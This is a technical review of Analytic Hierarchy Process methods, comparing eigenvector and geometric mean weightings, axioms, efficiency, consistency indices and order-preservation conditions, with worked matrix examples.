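$$\lambda_{\max}(w_2-w_3)=1.5\,(w_4-w_1),$$

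so the eigenvector puts 2 above 3 exactly because it puts 4 above 1.

Saaty's main argument for the eigenvector method is that weights must reflect indirect comparisons as well as direct ones. The entry of $A^2$ for $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_k a_{ik}a_{kj}$, and each product in this sum compares $i$ with $j$ through an alternative $k$. Similarly, the entries of $A^m$ sum over chains of $m$ comparisons. In *Decision-Making with the AHP* (Saaty, 2001), one alternative dominates another in $m$ steps if its row in $A^m$ has the larger sum. Averaging the normalised row sums over chains of every length gives the eigenvector in the limit. The longer chains add information when the matrix is inconsistent, but only repeat the direct comparisons when it is consistent, because then $A^m=n^{m-1}A$.

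Wedley and Choo call raising the matrix to powers an efficient and common way to compute the weights, but they find the higher-order calculations hard to understand.

### The geometric mean method

Lootsma treats the task as a regression problem. Let $r_{jk}$ be the ratio the person gave for $j$ over $k$, and $v_j$ the weight to be found. The method chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{j<k}\left(\ln r_{jk}-\ln v_j+\ln v_k\right)^2 .$$

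The logarithms make an estimate that is twice too large count as much as one that is half the correct size. Writing $u_j=\ln v_j$ and setting the derivative with respect to $u_j$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\ln r_{jk}-u_j+u_k\right)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\,u_j=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln r_{jk}+\sum_{k=1}^{n}u_k .$$

The data fix only the differences between the $u_j$, so one may choose the scale that makes them add up to zero. The last sum then disappears, and

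$$v_j=\Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{n}r_{jk}\Bigr)^{1/n}.$$

In the example, the row products are 1/2, 1, 1 and 2. Their fourth roots are 0.841, 1, 1 and 1.189, which normalise to weights of 0.209, 0.248, 0.248 and 0.295. Alternatives 2 and 3 tie because their rows contain the same four numbers, and the result does not depend on which opponent each number belongs to. With a progression factor of 2, the calculation amounts to averaging the gradation indices in each row. The averages are −0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, and the weights are proportional to 2 raised to these powers.

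The row geometric means are also the maximum likelihood estimate if random errors multiply the true ratios and the logarithms of these errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. In *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, Crawford and Williams (1985) report that the geometric mean preserved the true rank order of simulated judgements as well as the eigenvector or better. Lognormal errors favour the geometric mean by construction, but Crawford and Williams also ran simulations in which the errors were ratios of uniform random numbers.

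### Missing comparisons

If the person skips some pairs, the sum of squares simply runs over the remaining ones. The row geometric mean no longer gives the solution, but the derivatives still yield linear equations. For each alternative $j$,

$$d_j u_j-\sum_{k\text{ compared with }j}u_k=\sum_{k\text{ compared with }j}\ln r_{jk},$$

where $d_j$ is the number of alternatives that the person compared with $j$. These are the *normal equations* of the regression. Suppose the person never compares 2 with 4. With logarithms to base 2, so that an entry of 2 becomes 1, the equations for the four alternatives are

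$$\begin{aligned}
3u_1-u_2-u_3-u_4&=-1\\
2u_2-u_1-u_3&=-1\\
3u_3-u_1-u_2-u_4&=0\\
2u_4-u_1-u_3&=2 .
\end{aligned}$$

Setting $u_1=0$ gives $u_2=-0.375$, $u_3=0.25$ and $u_4=1.125$. The weights are 0.195, 0.150, 0.231 and 0.424. Alternative 2 drops from a tie for second place to last, because the missing comparison was its only win. The procedure can work with missing comparisons, but the result may depend heavily on which pairs the person skips.

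Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017) explain in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* that the solution is unique, apart from rescaling, if the comparisons connect all the alternatives directly or through others. If the alternatives fall into two groups with no comparison between them, the data don't determine how the weights in one group relate to those in the other.

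The eigenvector method, as Saaty formulated it in 1980, requires a judgement for every pair, which Lootsma considers a serious weakness. This matters most in large problems. For example, a full matrix for the 149 teams from the 2010 Chess Olympiad that Csató ranked would need 11,026 comparisons.

### Where the two methods must agree

In a consistent matrix, $a_{ij}=w_i/w_j$ and the weight vector $w$ is the eigenvector. The geometric mean of row $i$ is $w_i$ divided by the geometric mean of all the weights. That divisor is the same for every row, so the two methods give the same ratios of weights.

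For three alternatives, the row geometric means and the principal eigenvector give the same weights even when the matrix is inconsistent. Dividing each entry $a_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$, the ratio that the row geometric means imply, gives the error in that entry. By the definition of $v$, the errors in each row multiply to 1, so the first row of errors has the form $1,\,x,\,1/x$. By reciprocity, the second row is then $1/x,\,1,\,x$ and the third is $x,\,1/x,\,1$. All three rows have the same sum, so $v$ satisfies $Av=\lambda v$ with $\lambda=1+x+1/x$. Since $v$ is positive, it is the principal eigenvector.

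The argument fails for four alternatives because rows with equal products can have different sums. In the example, the errors are 0.42, 1, 1 and 2.38 in row 2, and 1.68, 1, 1 and 0.59 in row 3. The errors in each row multiply to 1, apart from rounding, but they add up to 4.80 in row 2 and 4.28 in row 3. In general, the geometric mean method chooses weights that make the products of the errors equal across rows, while the eigenvector method makes the sums equal.

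### Whether indirect comparisons require the eigenvector

Saaty's 1977 case for the eigenvector rested partly on continuity. The eigenvector gives the right weights for a consistent matrix and changes only slightly if the entries do, so small errors of judgement cause only small errors in the weights. Crawford and Williams point out that many other rules have both properties. Row sums and any single column of the matrix have them too, so this argument is no reason to prefer the eigenvector to those rules.

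By 2001 Saaty relied on order instead. He objects that closeness to the entries "says little about order", and that the infinitely many ways to measure closeness can produce contradictory rankings. His example is a matrix with rows (1, 2, 5), (1/2, 1, 7) and (1/5, 1/7, 1). Logarithmic least squares gives weights of 0.541, 0.382 and 0.077, while ordinary least squares gives 0.410, 0.514 and 0.076, which reverses the first two alternatives. But with three alternatives, logarithmic least squares gives the same weights as Saaty's own eigenvector method, so the example shows a problem with ordinary least squares and not with the logarithmic method he means to criticise.

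His general point about measures of closeness is sound. For instance, *Algebraic solution to constrained bi-criteria decision problem of rating alternatives* (Krivulin, 2021) minimises the largest logarithmic error instead of the sum of squares. Lootsma's choice needs a further reason, such as the statistical model of errors or the axioms discussed below.

The argument about chains is weaker than it first appears, because the geometric mean takes account of chains too. Consider all the two-step comparisons of $i$ with $j$. Their geometric mean is

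$$\Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{n}a_{ik}a_{kj}\Bigr)^{1/n}=\Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{n}a_{ik}\Bigr)^{1/n}\Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{n}a_{kj}\Bigr)^{1/n}=\frac{v_i}{v_j}.$$

Barzilai (1996), in *On the Derivation of AHP Priorities*, states the same result for chains of any length. Bozóki and Tsyganok instead handle indirect comparisons with *spanning trees*, which are sets of $n-1$ comparisons that connect all $n$ alternatives. A spanning tree contains no circle, so its comparisons are always consistent, and they determine a full set of weights. A complete matrix of four alternatives contains 16 spanning trees. Bozóki and Tsyganok prove that the geometric mean of the weights from all the trees is the logarithmic least squares solution, whether or not comparisons are missing.

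The two methods differ in how they combine chains. Suppose one chain makes $i$ four times as good as $j$ and another makes it a quarter as good. The geometric mean of 4 and 1/4 is 1, a tie. The arithmetic mean makes $i$ 2.125 times as good as $j$, but averaging the ratios of $j$ to $i$ makes $j$ 2.125 times as good as $i$. Saaty borrows the addition of chains from graph theory, where the powers of a matrix of zeros and ones count the paths between two points. Adding is the right way to count paths, but it is less obvious why one should add ratios.

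Saaty and Luis Vargas replied to the supporters of least squares in *Inconsistency and Rank Preservation* (1984). They argued that the powers of the matrix measure the cumulative dominance of one alternative over another, and that the eigenvector preserves the resulting order. Wang and Han report in *Rank preservation and rank structure of judgment matrix* that Saaty used rank preservation as a criterion for comparing methods, and showed that the eigenvector satisfies it in the limit, as chains of comparisons grow longer.

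Saaty and Vargas also gave an example in which the geometric mean ranks the alternatives differently from the eigenvector. Barzilai answers that graph theory has no standard notion of cumulative dominance, and that measuring order by matrix powers amounts to assuming the eigenvector method from the start. The second objection is correct, because for high powers every column of $A^m$ becomes proportional to the eigenvector, so the eigenvector must agree with the order found there. A disagreement with the geometric mean therefore shows only that the methods differ. Barzilai also claims that the eigenvector's ranking in this example depends on how one describes the judgements.

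### Asking which alternative is worse

An analyst could ask how many times worse one alternative is than another, instead of how many times better. Someone who thinks that $i$ is twice as good as $j$ should answer that $j$ is twice as bad as $i$. The answers then form the transpose of the original matrix, and its eigenvector measures how bad each alternative is. The reciprocals of these numbers should give the original weights, but they don't always. The eigenvector of the transpose is the left eigenvector of the original matrix, so the literature calls this problem *right-left asymmetry*.

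| Weights in the example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector, "how much better" | 0.218 | 0.258 | 0.235 | 0.289 |
| Eigenvector, "how much worse" | 0.214 | 0.239 | 0.263 | 0.284 |
| Row geometric mean, either question | 0.209 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.295 |

With the second question, the eigenvector ranks alternative 3 above alternative 2, because it now counts defeats by weak opponents more heavily and alternative 2 lost to the weakest one. Reversing the question turns each geometric mean into its reciprocal, so the geometric mean method gives the same weights either way.

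Charles Johnson, William Beine and Theodore Wang published this problem in 1979. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) describes their matrix, which also had four alternatives. The usual eigenvector gave the first 18.4% of the weight and the fourth 22.7%, while the other version gave them 20.1% and 19.3%. The consistency ratio was 0.33, well above Saaty's limit, but the problem also occurs within the limit. In a later example with five alternatives and a ratio of 0.082, the two versions disagree about which alternative is best.

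Alessio Ishizaka and Markus Lusti compared the versions on 2,500 simulated matrices with consistency ratios below 0.1, and concluded that only alternatives with close weights swap ranks. Csató has since found an exception. In a matrix of five alternatives whose consistency ratio is also below 0.1, one version gives the top two alternatives weights of 38.1% and 33.2%, and the other gives them 33.4% and 37.8%. He also simulated 18 million matrices and found that the row geometric mean usually lies between the two eigenvectors.

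Saaty's defenders can say that the AHP asks which alternative is better, so the eigenvector for that question is the relevant one. Barzilai replies by imagining two computer programs that take the same judgements from the same person and display the weights as a graph. One program codes the judgements internally as "better" and the other as "worse". If both use the eigenvector, the graphs may differ even though the judgements are the same. Saaty cannot easily reject this argument, because the reciprocity axiom of his own method treats the two codings as the same information. A supporter of the eigenvector therefore has to explain why the direction of the question should affect the weights.

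### What the axioms ask for

Another way to choose a method is to list the properties it should have, called axioms, and prove that only one method has them all. Every set of axioms described here includes *correctness*, which requires the method to reproduce the underlying weights of any consistent matrix. Both methods satisfy correctness, so the dispute concerns the other axioms.

Jonathan Barzilai, Wade Cook and Boaz Golany published a characterisation of the geometric mean in 1987. Csató (2018) summarises their distinctive axiom in *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method*. Averaging several comparison matrices entry by entry with the geometric mean and then deriving weights must give the same result as deriving weights from each matrix and then averaging those weights geometrically. Only the geometric mean satisfies this axiom together with correctness and the requirement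 that the order of the alternatives makes no difference.

To see why, pick one alternative and average the matrix over every possible relabelling of the others. In the averaged matrix, the chosen alternative has the same ratio to each of the others, the geometric mean of its $n-1$ comparisons. The others all tie, because every comparison between them appears equally often in both directions. This matrix is consistent, so correctness determines its weights. If the weights multiply to 1, the chosen alternative's weight is the geometric mean of its original row. Relabelling the others does not affect its weight in any of the separate matrices, so by the aggregation axiom it has the same weight in the original matrix.

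A supporter of the eigenvector need not accept the aggregation axiom. The axiom concerns several matrices, but a single person judging under one criterion has only one. It also prescribes geometric averaging, which comes close to assuming the answer. Csató does not think the axiom should be adopted immediately either. It is more persuasive when several people give judgements, because the two routes then correspond to two real procedures.

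Barzilai's 1996 paper derives the geometric mean from correctness and one other axiom, that the weight of an alternative must not depend on comparisons among the other alternatives. Suppose we keep row $i$ and replace every other comparison with the value that makes the matrix consistent. The weight of $i$ stays the same by this axiom, so by correctness it must be the geometric mean of row $i$. (The weights must again multiply to 1, since normalising them to add up to 1 would make each weight depend on the other rows.) But the axiom directly contradicts Saaty's argument about chains. In the example, he thinks that the comparison between 4 and 1 should affect how much credit 2 gets for beating 4. Csató is also uncomfortable with the axiom, even though he is sympathetic to the geometric mean.

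Csató's own axiom requires the weights to stay the same when, for any three alternatives $i$, $j$ and $k$, the entries for $i$ over $j$, $j$ over $k$ and $k$ over $i$ are multiplied by the same positive number and their reciprocal entries are adjusted to match. He motivates this with a sports competition in which three players beat one another in a circle by equal margins. The final ranking should stay the same if all three margins grow equally or all three games become draws.

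The geometric mean satisfies this axiom because the change multiplies one entry in each of the three rows by the number and divides another by it. Csató then proves that at most $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ such changes are needed to turn any matrix into a consistent one with the same row geometric means. Correctness determines the weights of this final matrix, so any rule that satisfies both axioms must be the geometric mean.

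The 4 by 4 example contains such a circle: alternative 1 beats 2, 2 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, each by a factor of 2. Replacing these three wins with ties leaves the geometric means unchanged, but the eigenvector becomes (0.209, 0.239, 0.253, 0.299), which ranks alternative 3 above 2 instead of below it. Alternative 2's lead over 3 therefore came entirely from the circle, which by itself favours none of its members.

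This argument is harder for a supporter of the eigenvector to answer than Barzilai's, because the axiom allows indirect comparisons to count. A supporter could still reject the axiom, because two of the judgements in a circle may be accurate and the third badly wrong, in which case spreading the correction evenly over all three is a mistake. Csató grants this, but thinks an even correction is reasonable when nothing else is known. He claims only that anyone who accepts both axioms must accept the geometric mean.

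Axioms can also lead to the eigenvector. Csató reports that János Fichtner characterised the geometric mean with four axioms in 1984, and in 1986 obtained the eigenvector by replacing one of them, power invariance, with a rank preservation axiom. These characterisations show which axioms are in dispute, but not which ones to accept.

*Monotonicity* is much harder to reject. It requires that if someone raises the ratio of $i$ to $j$ and changes nothing else, $i$ does not fall below an alternative that it previously matched or beat. The geometric mean always satisfies this, since the product of row $i$ rises, that of row $j$ falls and the other products stay the same. The eigenvector can violate it. Bozóki and Csató give a matrix of six alternatives in which raising the ratio of 1 to 2 from 0.3 to 0.5 moves alternative 1 from above alternative 5 to below it.

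In practice the danger seems small. Csató and Dóra Gréta Petróczy checked all 24,137,569 matrices of four alternatives on Saaty's scale, raising one entry at a time to the next grade, and found no violation. They also tested millions of random matrices with five to nine alternatives, and the ranking never violated monotonicity when the consistency ratio was below 0.2. Violations reached a frequency of about 2% among heavily inconsistent matrices, which Saaty would not accept.

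### Efficiency

A weight vector is *efficient* if no other vector brings some ratio $w_i/w_j$ closer to its matrix entry $a_{ij}$ without moving another ratio further from its entry. An inefficient vector is therefore a poor summary of the judgements by any reasonable standard of closeness.

The eigenvector can be inefficient even when the matrix meets Saaty's limit. Bozóki and Csató give an example with four alternatives and a consistency ratio of 0.074. The person judges the first alternative to be twice as good as the second, 4 times as good as the third and 7 times as good as the fourth. The second is 3 times as good as the third and twice as good as the fourth, and the third is 3 times as good as the fourth.

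The eigenvector of this matrix gives the alternatives 51.56, 26.34, 14.20 and 7.90% of the weight. The implied ratios of the first alternative to the others are 1.96, 3.63 and 6.52, all lower than the person's judgments of 2, 4 and 7. Raising the first weight by about 2% brings all three ratios closer to those judgments, at 2, 3.71 and 6.66, without changing the ratios among the other three alternatives.

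Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, give a general test for this. An arrow runs from $i$ to $j$ whenever $w_i/w_j$ is at least as large as $a_{ij}$. The vector is efficient exactly when a path of arrows leads from every alternative to every other. Otherwise, some group of alternatives has no arrow leading out of it, so every ratio of a member's weight to a non-member's is too low. Raising all the group's weights by the same small factor then improves these ratios and leaves the others unchanged. In the matrix above, the first alternative forms such a group by itself. In the earlier example of Calvo and Mazurek, the eigenvector passes the test because the arrows include the circuit 1 → 3 → 4 → 2 → 1.

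The geometric mean always passes because its normal equations make the logarithmic errors $\ln a_{ij}-\ln v_i+\ln v_j$ sum to zero in each row. Adding the rows for any group of alternatives cancels the errors inside the group, so the errors between members and non-members also sum to zero. These errors cannot all be positive, so the ratios of a group's members to non-members are never all too low.

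Bozóki and Csató report an earlier simulation in which Furtado and Johnson drew 50,000 random matrices of each size. The eigenvector was inefficient for about 10% of the matrices with four to six alternatives, and for fewer than 1% of those with 17 or more. Random matrices are a poor guide to real judgements, but for every size from four upwards, some matrices arbitrarily close to consistent also have inefficient eigenvectors. In a survey on public transport, the only matrix with more than three alternatives had an inefficient eigenvector.

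Saaty requires the weight ratios to be close to the judgements as well as to express their order, so he cannot fully dismiss the objection by replying that closeness is not the purpose of the weights. His complaint that there are infinitely many measures of closeness does not answer the objection, because the improved vector is at least as close in every entry, so there is no need to choose a measure. The practical loss may still be slight. In the example above, the correction moves about half a percentage point of weight and leaves the ranking unchanged.

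Efficiency is not unique to the geometric mean either. Any single column of a comparison matrix is an efficient weight vector, although it uses only $n-1$ of the judgements. *Efficient vectors in priority setting methodology* (2023) extends this result to the geometric mean of any selection of columns, and in some of its numerical examples, using a selection gives better results than using all the columns.

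## Measuring inconsistency and what a low value guarantees

The eigenvector and the geometric mean both produce weights from any comparison matrix, even one filled in at random. The weights alone do not show whether the judgements behind them conflict, so the analyst needs a separate measure of inconsistency.

### Saaty's consistency ratio

Saaty's *consistency index* measures how far $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeds $n$, its value for a consistent matrix:

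$$\mathrm{CI}=\frac{\lambda_{\max}-n}{n-1}.$$

With eigenvector weights, the errors in each row (each judgement divided by the corresponding ratio of weights) add up to $\lambda_{\max}$, and the diagonal entry contributes 1. Dividing by $n-1$ therefore makes the index the average amount by which the other $n-1$ errors in any row exceed 1.

Saaty judges whether a consistency index (CI) is large by comparing it with the average for random matrices. According to Tomashevskii (2014), in *Geometric Mean Method for Judgement Matrices*, Saaty generated 500 random reciprocal matrices of a given size, with entries from the values 1/9 to 9 on his own scale, and took the average of their consistency indices as the *random index* (RI). The consistency ratio is CI/RI, and Saaty wants the person to re-examine the judgements if it is above 0.10. He later set tighter limits for small matrices, 0.05 for three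 items and 0.08 for four.

The random index is an estimate. The ratio of 0.033 for the car buyer's reliability matrix implies an index of about 0.58 for three items. Hayashi's average over all possible matrices was 0.52, which would raise the ratio to 0.037. A more basic problem is that the 0.10 cut-off is a convention. A matrix passes if it is at most a tenth as inconsistent as an average random one, which is not a demanding standard. In *Relative Measurement of the Consistency Ratio*, Wedley calls the cut-off "an inconsistent rule" because it discriminates more sharply at some matrix sizes than at others, and proposes measuring the distance from perfect consistency instead of from randomness. Saaty's tighter limits for small matrices partly meet this objection.

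### The geometric consistency index

An analyst who uses the geometric mean has no need of $\lambda_{\max}$, but the regression leaves residuals. Crawford and Williams suggested measuring inconsistency by the variance that these residuals imply. Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez (2003), in *The geometric consistency index*, gave the measure its name and supplied limits for it:

$$\mathrm{GCI}=\frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{i<j}\left(\ln a_{ij}-\ln v_i+\ln v_j\right)^2 .$$

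A complete matrix has $n(n-1)/2$ residuals, and fitting the weights uses $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The formula divides by the remaining $(n-1)(n-2)/2$. If the person skips some pairs, the natural divisor is the number of comparisons made minus $n-1$. If the person makes only the $n-1$ comparisons needed to link all the alternatives, no degrees of freedom remain and the analyst can't measure consistency.

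The limits are about 0.31 for three items, 0.35 for four and 0.37 for more. (Tomashevskii prints them ten times too small, but accepts a matrix with an index of 0.27.) They correspond to a consistency ratio of 0.10. When the errors are small,

$$\mathrm{GCI}\approx\frac{2n}{n-2}\,\mathrm{CI},$$

so for three items the limit is about 6 × 0.10 × 0.52 = 0.31. The geometric index therefore takes over Saaty's convention and gives it no independent support.

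### Three items and one cycle

In the car buyer's reliability matrix on Saaty's scale, the route from A to C through B gives 3 × 3 = 9 and the direct answer is 5, so the mismatch is

$$p=\frac{a_{12}\,a_{23}}{a_{13}}=\frac{9}{5}=1.8 .$$

With three items, every error off the diagonal is either $x$ or $1/x$, and multiplying the errors around the cycle gives $x^3=p$. Here $x=1.216$, so $\lambda_{\max}=1+x+1/x=3.039$ and CI is 0.019. The three squared residuals are all equal to $(\ln x)^2$, so GCI is 0.115. In general,

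$$\mathrm{CI}=\frac{p^{1/3}+p^{-1/3}-2}{2},\qquad \mathrm{GCI}=\frac{(\ln p)^2}{3}.$$

Both indices depend only on $p$. They are zero when $p=1$, grow as $p$ moves away from 1, and have the same value for $p$ and $1/p$. For three items, they always rank two matrices in the same order of consistency, so any apparent conflict between them comes from the cutoffs the analyst chooses.

A larger matrix contains many such triads. Because the residuals in each row sum to zero, the GCI of the whole matrix is exactly the average of the values for its triads. This makes the index easy to interpret, but the average can hide one very inconsistent triad among consistent ones.

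### What to inspect when there is no cut-off

Lootsma's account of the logarithmic regression gives no threshold equivalent to the 0.10 rule. This fits his view that the 1–9 scale causes much of the inconsistency, but a better scale cannot remove real contradictions in a person's judgments. His sensitivity analysis with short and long scales does not help assess inconsistency either, because changing $\gamma$ multiplies every logarithmic residual by the same factor. A REMBRANDT user could calculate the GCI, although its limits come from random matrices on Saaty's scale.

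Looking at the residuals one by one is more informative. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, give a matrix that shows why:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **b** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| **c** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **d** | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **e** | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

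The consistency ratio is 0.07 and the GCI is 0.26, so the matrix passes both tests. Yet the eigenvector ranks a above b, with weights of 0.341 and 0.313, even though the person judges b to be twice as good as a. The geometric mean also ranks a above b, since the product of row a is 30 and that of row b is 16.

Three comparisons account for 96% of the sum of squared residuals. The geometric mean weights make a 1.13 times as good as b, where the person said one half. They make a 2.27 times as good as e, where the person said 4, and b twice as good as e, where the person judged them equal. No other entry is off by more than a factor of 1.22. Going from a to e through b gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, while the direct answer is 4, eight times as large. Taken alone, this triad has a GCI of 1.44, more than four times the limit for three items.

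Ishizaka and Siraj doubt that such a contradiction exists in the person's mind, and suspect that the person's attention wavered or that the differences were too small to notice. Their remedy is a program that warns people about a strong local inconsistency while they are still entering judgements, whereas some other programs adjust the matrix automatically afterwards. They cite experiments in which people preferred the weights from their own inconsistent matrix to those from the corrected one, which is a good reason for asking the person who made the judgements to review the triad.

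Regression also provides overall statistics. Korhonen (2008), in *Setting "Condition of Order Preservation" Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, mentions $R^2$, the share of variation that the weights explain, and various significance tests. But $R^2$ can be high simply because the alternatives differ greatly, and it does not show where the contradictions are.

### The condition of order preservation

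A person who has passed the test might reasonably expect the weights to respect the judgements at least in order. Bana e Costa and Vansnick (2008), in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, turn this expectation into a requirement. Suppose the person prefers $i$ to $j$ and $k$ to $l$, and the first preference is the stronger. Then the weights should satisfy

$$w_i>w_j,\qquad w_k>w_l,\qquad \frac{w_i}{w_j}>\frac{w_k}{w_l}$$

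whenever some set of weights can do so for all the judgements at once. They call this the *condition of order preservation*. The first two inequalities preserve the direction of each preference, and the third preserves the order of their strengths.

If no judgement $a_{ij}$ differs from the ratio of the weights $w_i/w_j$ by more than a factor $E$, then $w_i/w_j\ge a_{ij}/E$, so the weights cannot reverse a judgement larger than $E$. Two preferences also keep their order of strength if one is more than $E^2$ times the other. Kułakowski (2013), in *Notes on discrepancy in the pairwise comparisons method*, developed a criterion of this kind from the gap between the judgements and the weights. *When is the condition of order preservation met?* (2018) adds that, for the geometric mean, how strong the judgements must be depends only on the inconsistency of the matrix.

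The bound is easy to derive for the geometric mean. The error in an entry is the geometric mean of $n$ products around cycles of three, two of which are trivially 1. If the worst triad is off by a factor $T$, then $E$ is at most $T^{(n-2)/n}$. In the matrix above $T$ is 8, so $E$ is at most $8^{3/5}$, or about 3.5. Judgements of 4 and 5 are therefore certain to keep their direction, which a consistency ratio of 0.07 does not guarantee. The bound does not rule out a reversal of the 2 for b over a.

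Bana e Costa and Vansnick show that the eigenvector can violate the condition at a consistency ratio of 0.05. In their first example, the first of five alternatives beats the others by factors of 2, 3, 5 and 9. The second beats those after it by 2, 4 and 9, the third by 2 and 8, and the fourth beats the fifth by 7. The fourth alternative's advantage over the fifth (7) is judged larger than the first's advantage over the fourth (5), so the ratio of their weights should also be larger, but the eigenvector makes it smaller.

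| | First over fourth | Fourth over fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement on the 1–9 scale | 5 | 7 |
| Eigenvector | 4.22 | 3.74 |
| Geometric mean | 4.34 | 3.80 |
| Weights proposed by Bana e Costa and Vansnick | 3.08 | 6.25 |

The proposed weights satisfy the condition for every pair, so the person's answers were compatible with it. The geometric mean also violates the condition. Bana e Costa and Vansnick say that their criticism applies to any method that does not guarantee it.

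### Replies to the condition

Korhonen objects that the condition counts only direct judgements. The matrix contains four estimates of the fourth alternative's advantage over the fifth: the direct judgement of 7, and indirect estimates of 1.8, 2.25 and 4 through the other alternatives. Their geometric mean is 3.26, compared with 4.19 for the first alternative's advantage over the fourth. So when all the estimates are counted, the first's advantage over the fourth is larger, and the weights correctly reflect this despite the direct judgement of 7.

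This reply is good in general but weaker for this example. If the fourth alternative is 7 times as good as the fifth, consistency requires a value of 35 for the first over the fifth, but Saaty's scale stops at 9. Part of the indirect evidence against the 7 therefore comes from answers already at the top of the scale. Korhonen's test supports this. When he replaces the 9, 9 and 8 in the comparisons against the fifth alternative with the consistent values 35, 28 and 14, the regression weights satisfy the condition.

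On Lootsma's natural scale, all ten comparisons meet the condition, although the answers are still inconsistent. This assumes that each step up Saaty's scale becomes one step of the gradation index, so that 5 becomes 4 and 7 becomes 6. The row averages of the index are then 3, 2.2, 1, −0.4 and −5.8. The first alternative leads the fourth by 3.4 steps, and the fourth leads the fifth by 5.4. The improvement comes from the scale, because the geometric mean fails the condition on the 1–9 numbers. One example does not show how often changing the scale would help.

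Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reject the condition. They argue that any sensible method meets it when the judgements are consistent, but that when they are inconsistent, a direct preference for $i$ over $j$ need not mean that $i$ deserves the larger weight. In their view, only the eigenvector captures dominance through longer chains of comparisons, so imposing the condition is likely to produce wrong weights. They also object that imposing it alters judgements without asking the person who made them, and that the optimisation behind MACBETH, a rival method that Bana e Costa helped to develop, has no unique solution.

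The argument from chains has the same weakness as before, since the geometric mean uses chains too. Where no weights can satisfy the condition, Bana e Costa and Vansnick would discuss the judgements with the person before proposing any weights, so they don't want to override anyone silently. The complaint about uniqueness is stronger. *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation* (2024) describes rankings that meet the condition as indisputable. The condition does fix the order under a single criterion if the person states a strict preference for every pair. But it leaves a range of possible weights, and different weights in that range can give different final rankings when the method combines several criteria.

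Saaty's comparison of national wealth has a consistency ratio of 0.08, yet Bana e Costa and Vansnick count five violations of the condition in it. In one, the judgements make the United States 4 times as wealthy as the Soviet Union and Japan 3 times as wealthy as France, but the weights give the first pair the smaller ratio, 1.86 against 2.37. They acknowledge that the weights are still remarkably close to the countries' actual shares of output, so weights that violate the condition can be accurate. Their alternative weights satisfy the condition and differ from Saaty's by at most 0.017 for any country, so meeting it need not make the weights much less accurate.

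### Judgements that no weights can respect

The consistency ratio also fails to identify matrices for which the condition is impossible. In another example from Bana e Costa and Vansnick, the person's answers require both

$$\frac{w_1}{w_3}>\frac{w_2}{w_4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{w_3}{w_4}>\frac{w_1}{w_2}.$$

Multiplying the two inequalities gives $w_1/w_4>w_1/w_4$, so no weights can satisfy both. The consistency ratio is only 0.03, lower than in the examples where suitable weights exist. The contradiction depends only on the order of the answers, so it would occur on any scale that gives stronger labels higher values.

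Passing the consistency test does not limit the errors in the weights either. Tomashevskii treats the $n$ estimates of each weight in a row as repeated measurements and reports their standard deviation. Saaty and Vargas's example of the eigenvector and geometric mean disagreeing has a consistency ratio of 0.08. The eigenvector gives the top two alternatives weights of 0.355 ± 0.155 and 0.346 ± 0.063, and the geometric mean reverses their order by a similarly small margin. Tomashevskii concludes that the matrix does not support either order. The intervals are wide because they show the spread of single estimates, not the uncertainty of their average. Dividing by $\sqrt5$ would narrow them, but they would still overlap heavily. The calculation also assumes the estimates are independent, although they share the same weights. Even so, a user who sees such a small lead should treat the two alternatives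 as tied.

### How often the weights contradict a direct judgement

Furtado and Johnson counted the pairs whose weights were in the opposite order to the direct judgement, which violates the simplest part of the condition. For each matrix size from 2 to 25, they generated 50,000 matrices by filling a table with random numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing each entry by its mirror image across the diagonal.

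| Number of items | Eigenvector | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 29.5% | 27.6% |
| 5 | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| 7 | 38.9% | 34.2% |
| 10 | 42.4% | 37.1% |
| 25 | 47.0% | 41.9% |

The two methods necessarily tie for three items, and the geometric mean does better at every larger size shown. Weights chosen at random contradict about half of the judgements.

These percentages would be alarming for real decisions, but they come from random matrices, which are far less orderly than human judgements. Each comparison in a random matrix is independent of the others, so there is no underlying ranking for the weights to recover. A buyer who compares ten cars usually has at least a rough order in mind, whereas in a random matrix of ten items, the chance that all 45 preferences fit a single order is 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million. For five items it is about 12%.

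Furtado and Johnson call a matrix without ties *order transitive* if the preferences fit a single order, so that whenever $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, $i$ also beats $k$. Counting each item's wins is enough to check this, because one item must beat all the others, another all but one, and so on down to an item that beats none. They prove that a matrix without ties is order transitive exactly when it has an efficient weight vector whose weights are all different and agree with every preference. Otherwise, no weight vector can agree with every preference. With three or four items, reversing one judgement is always enough to restore a single order, but with five it may take three.

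A matrix can have a low inconsistency index without being order-transitive, or the reverse, as two small examples show. In the first, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a factor of 1.1. The consistency ratio is below 0.01, but any ranking without ties must contradict at least one of the three judgements. In the second, A beats B by a factor of 9, B beats C by 9 and A beats C by only 2. The consistency ratio is about 1.5, fifteen times the usual limit, yet the weights rank A first, B second and C third, which matches the order in all three judgements.

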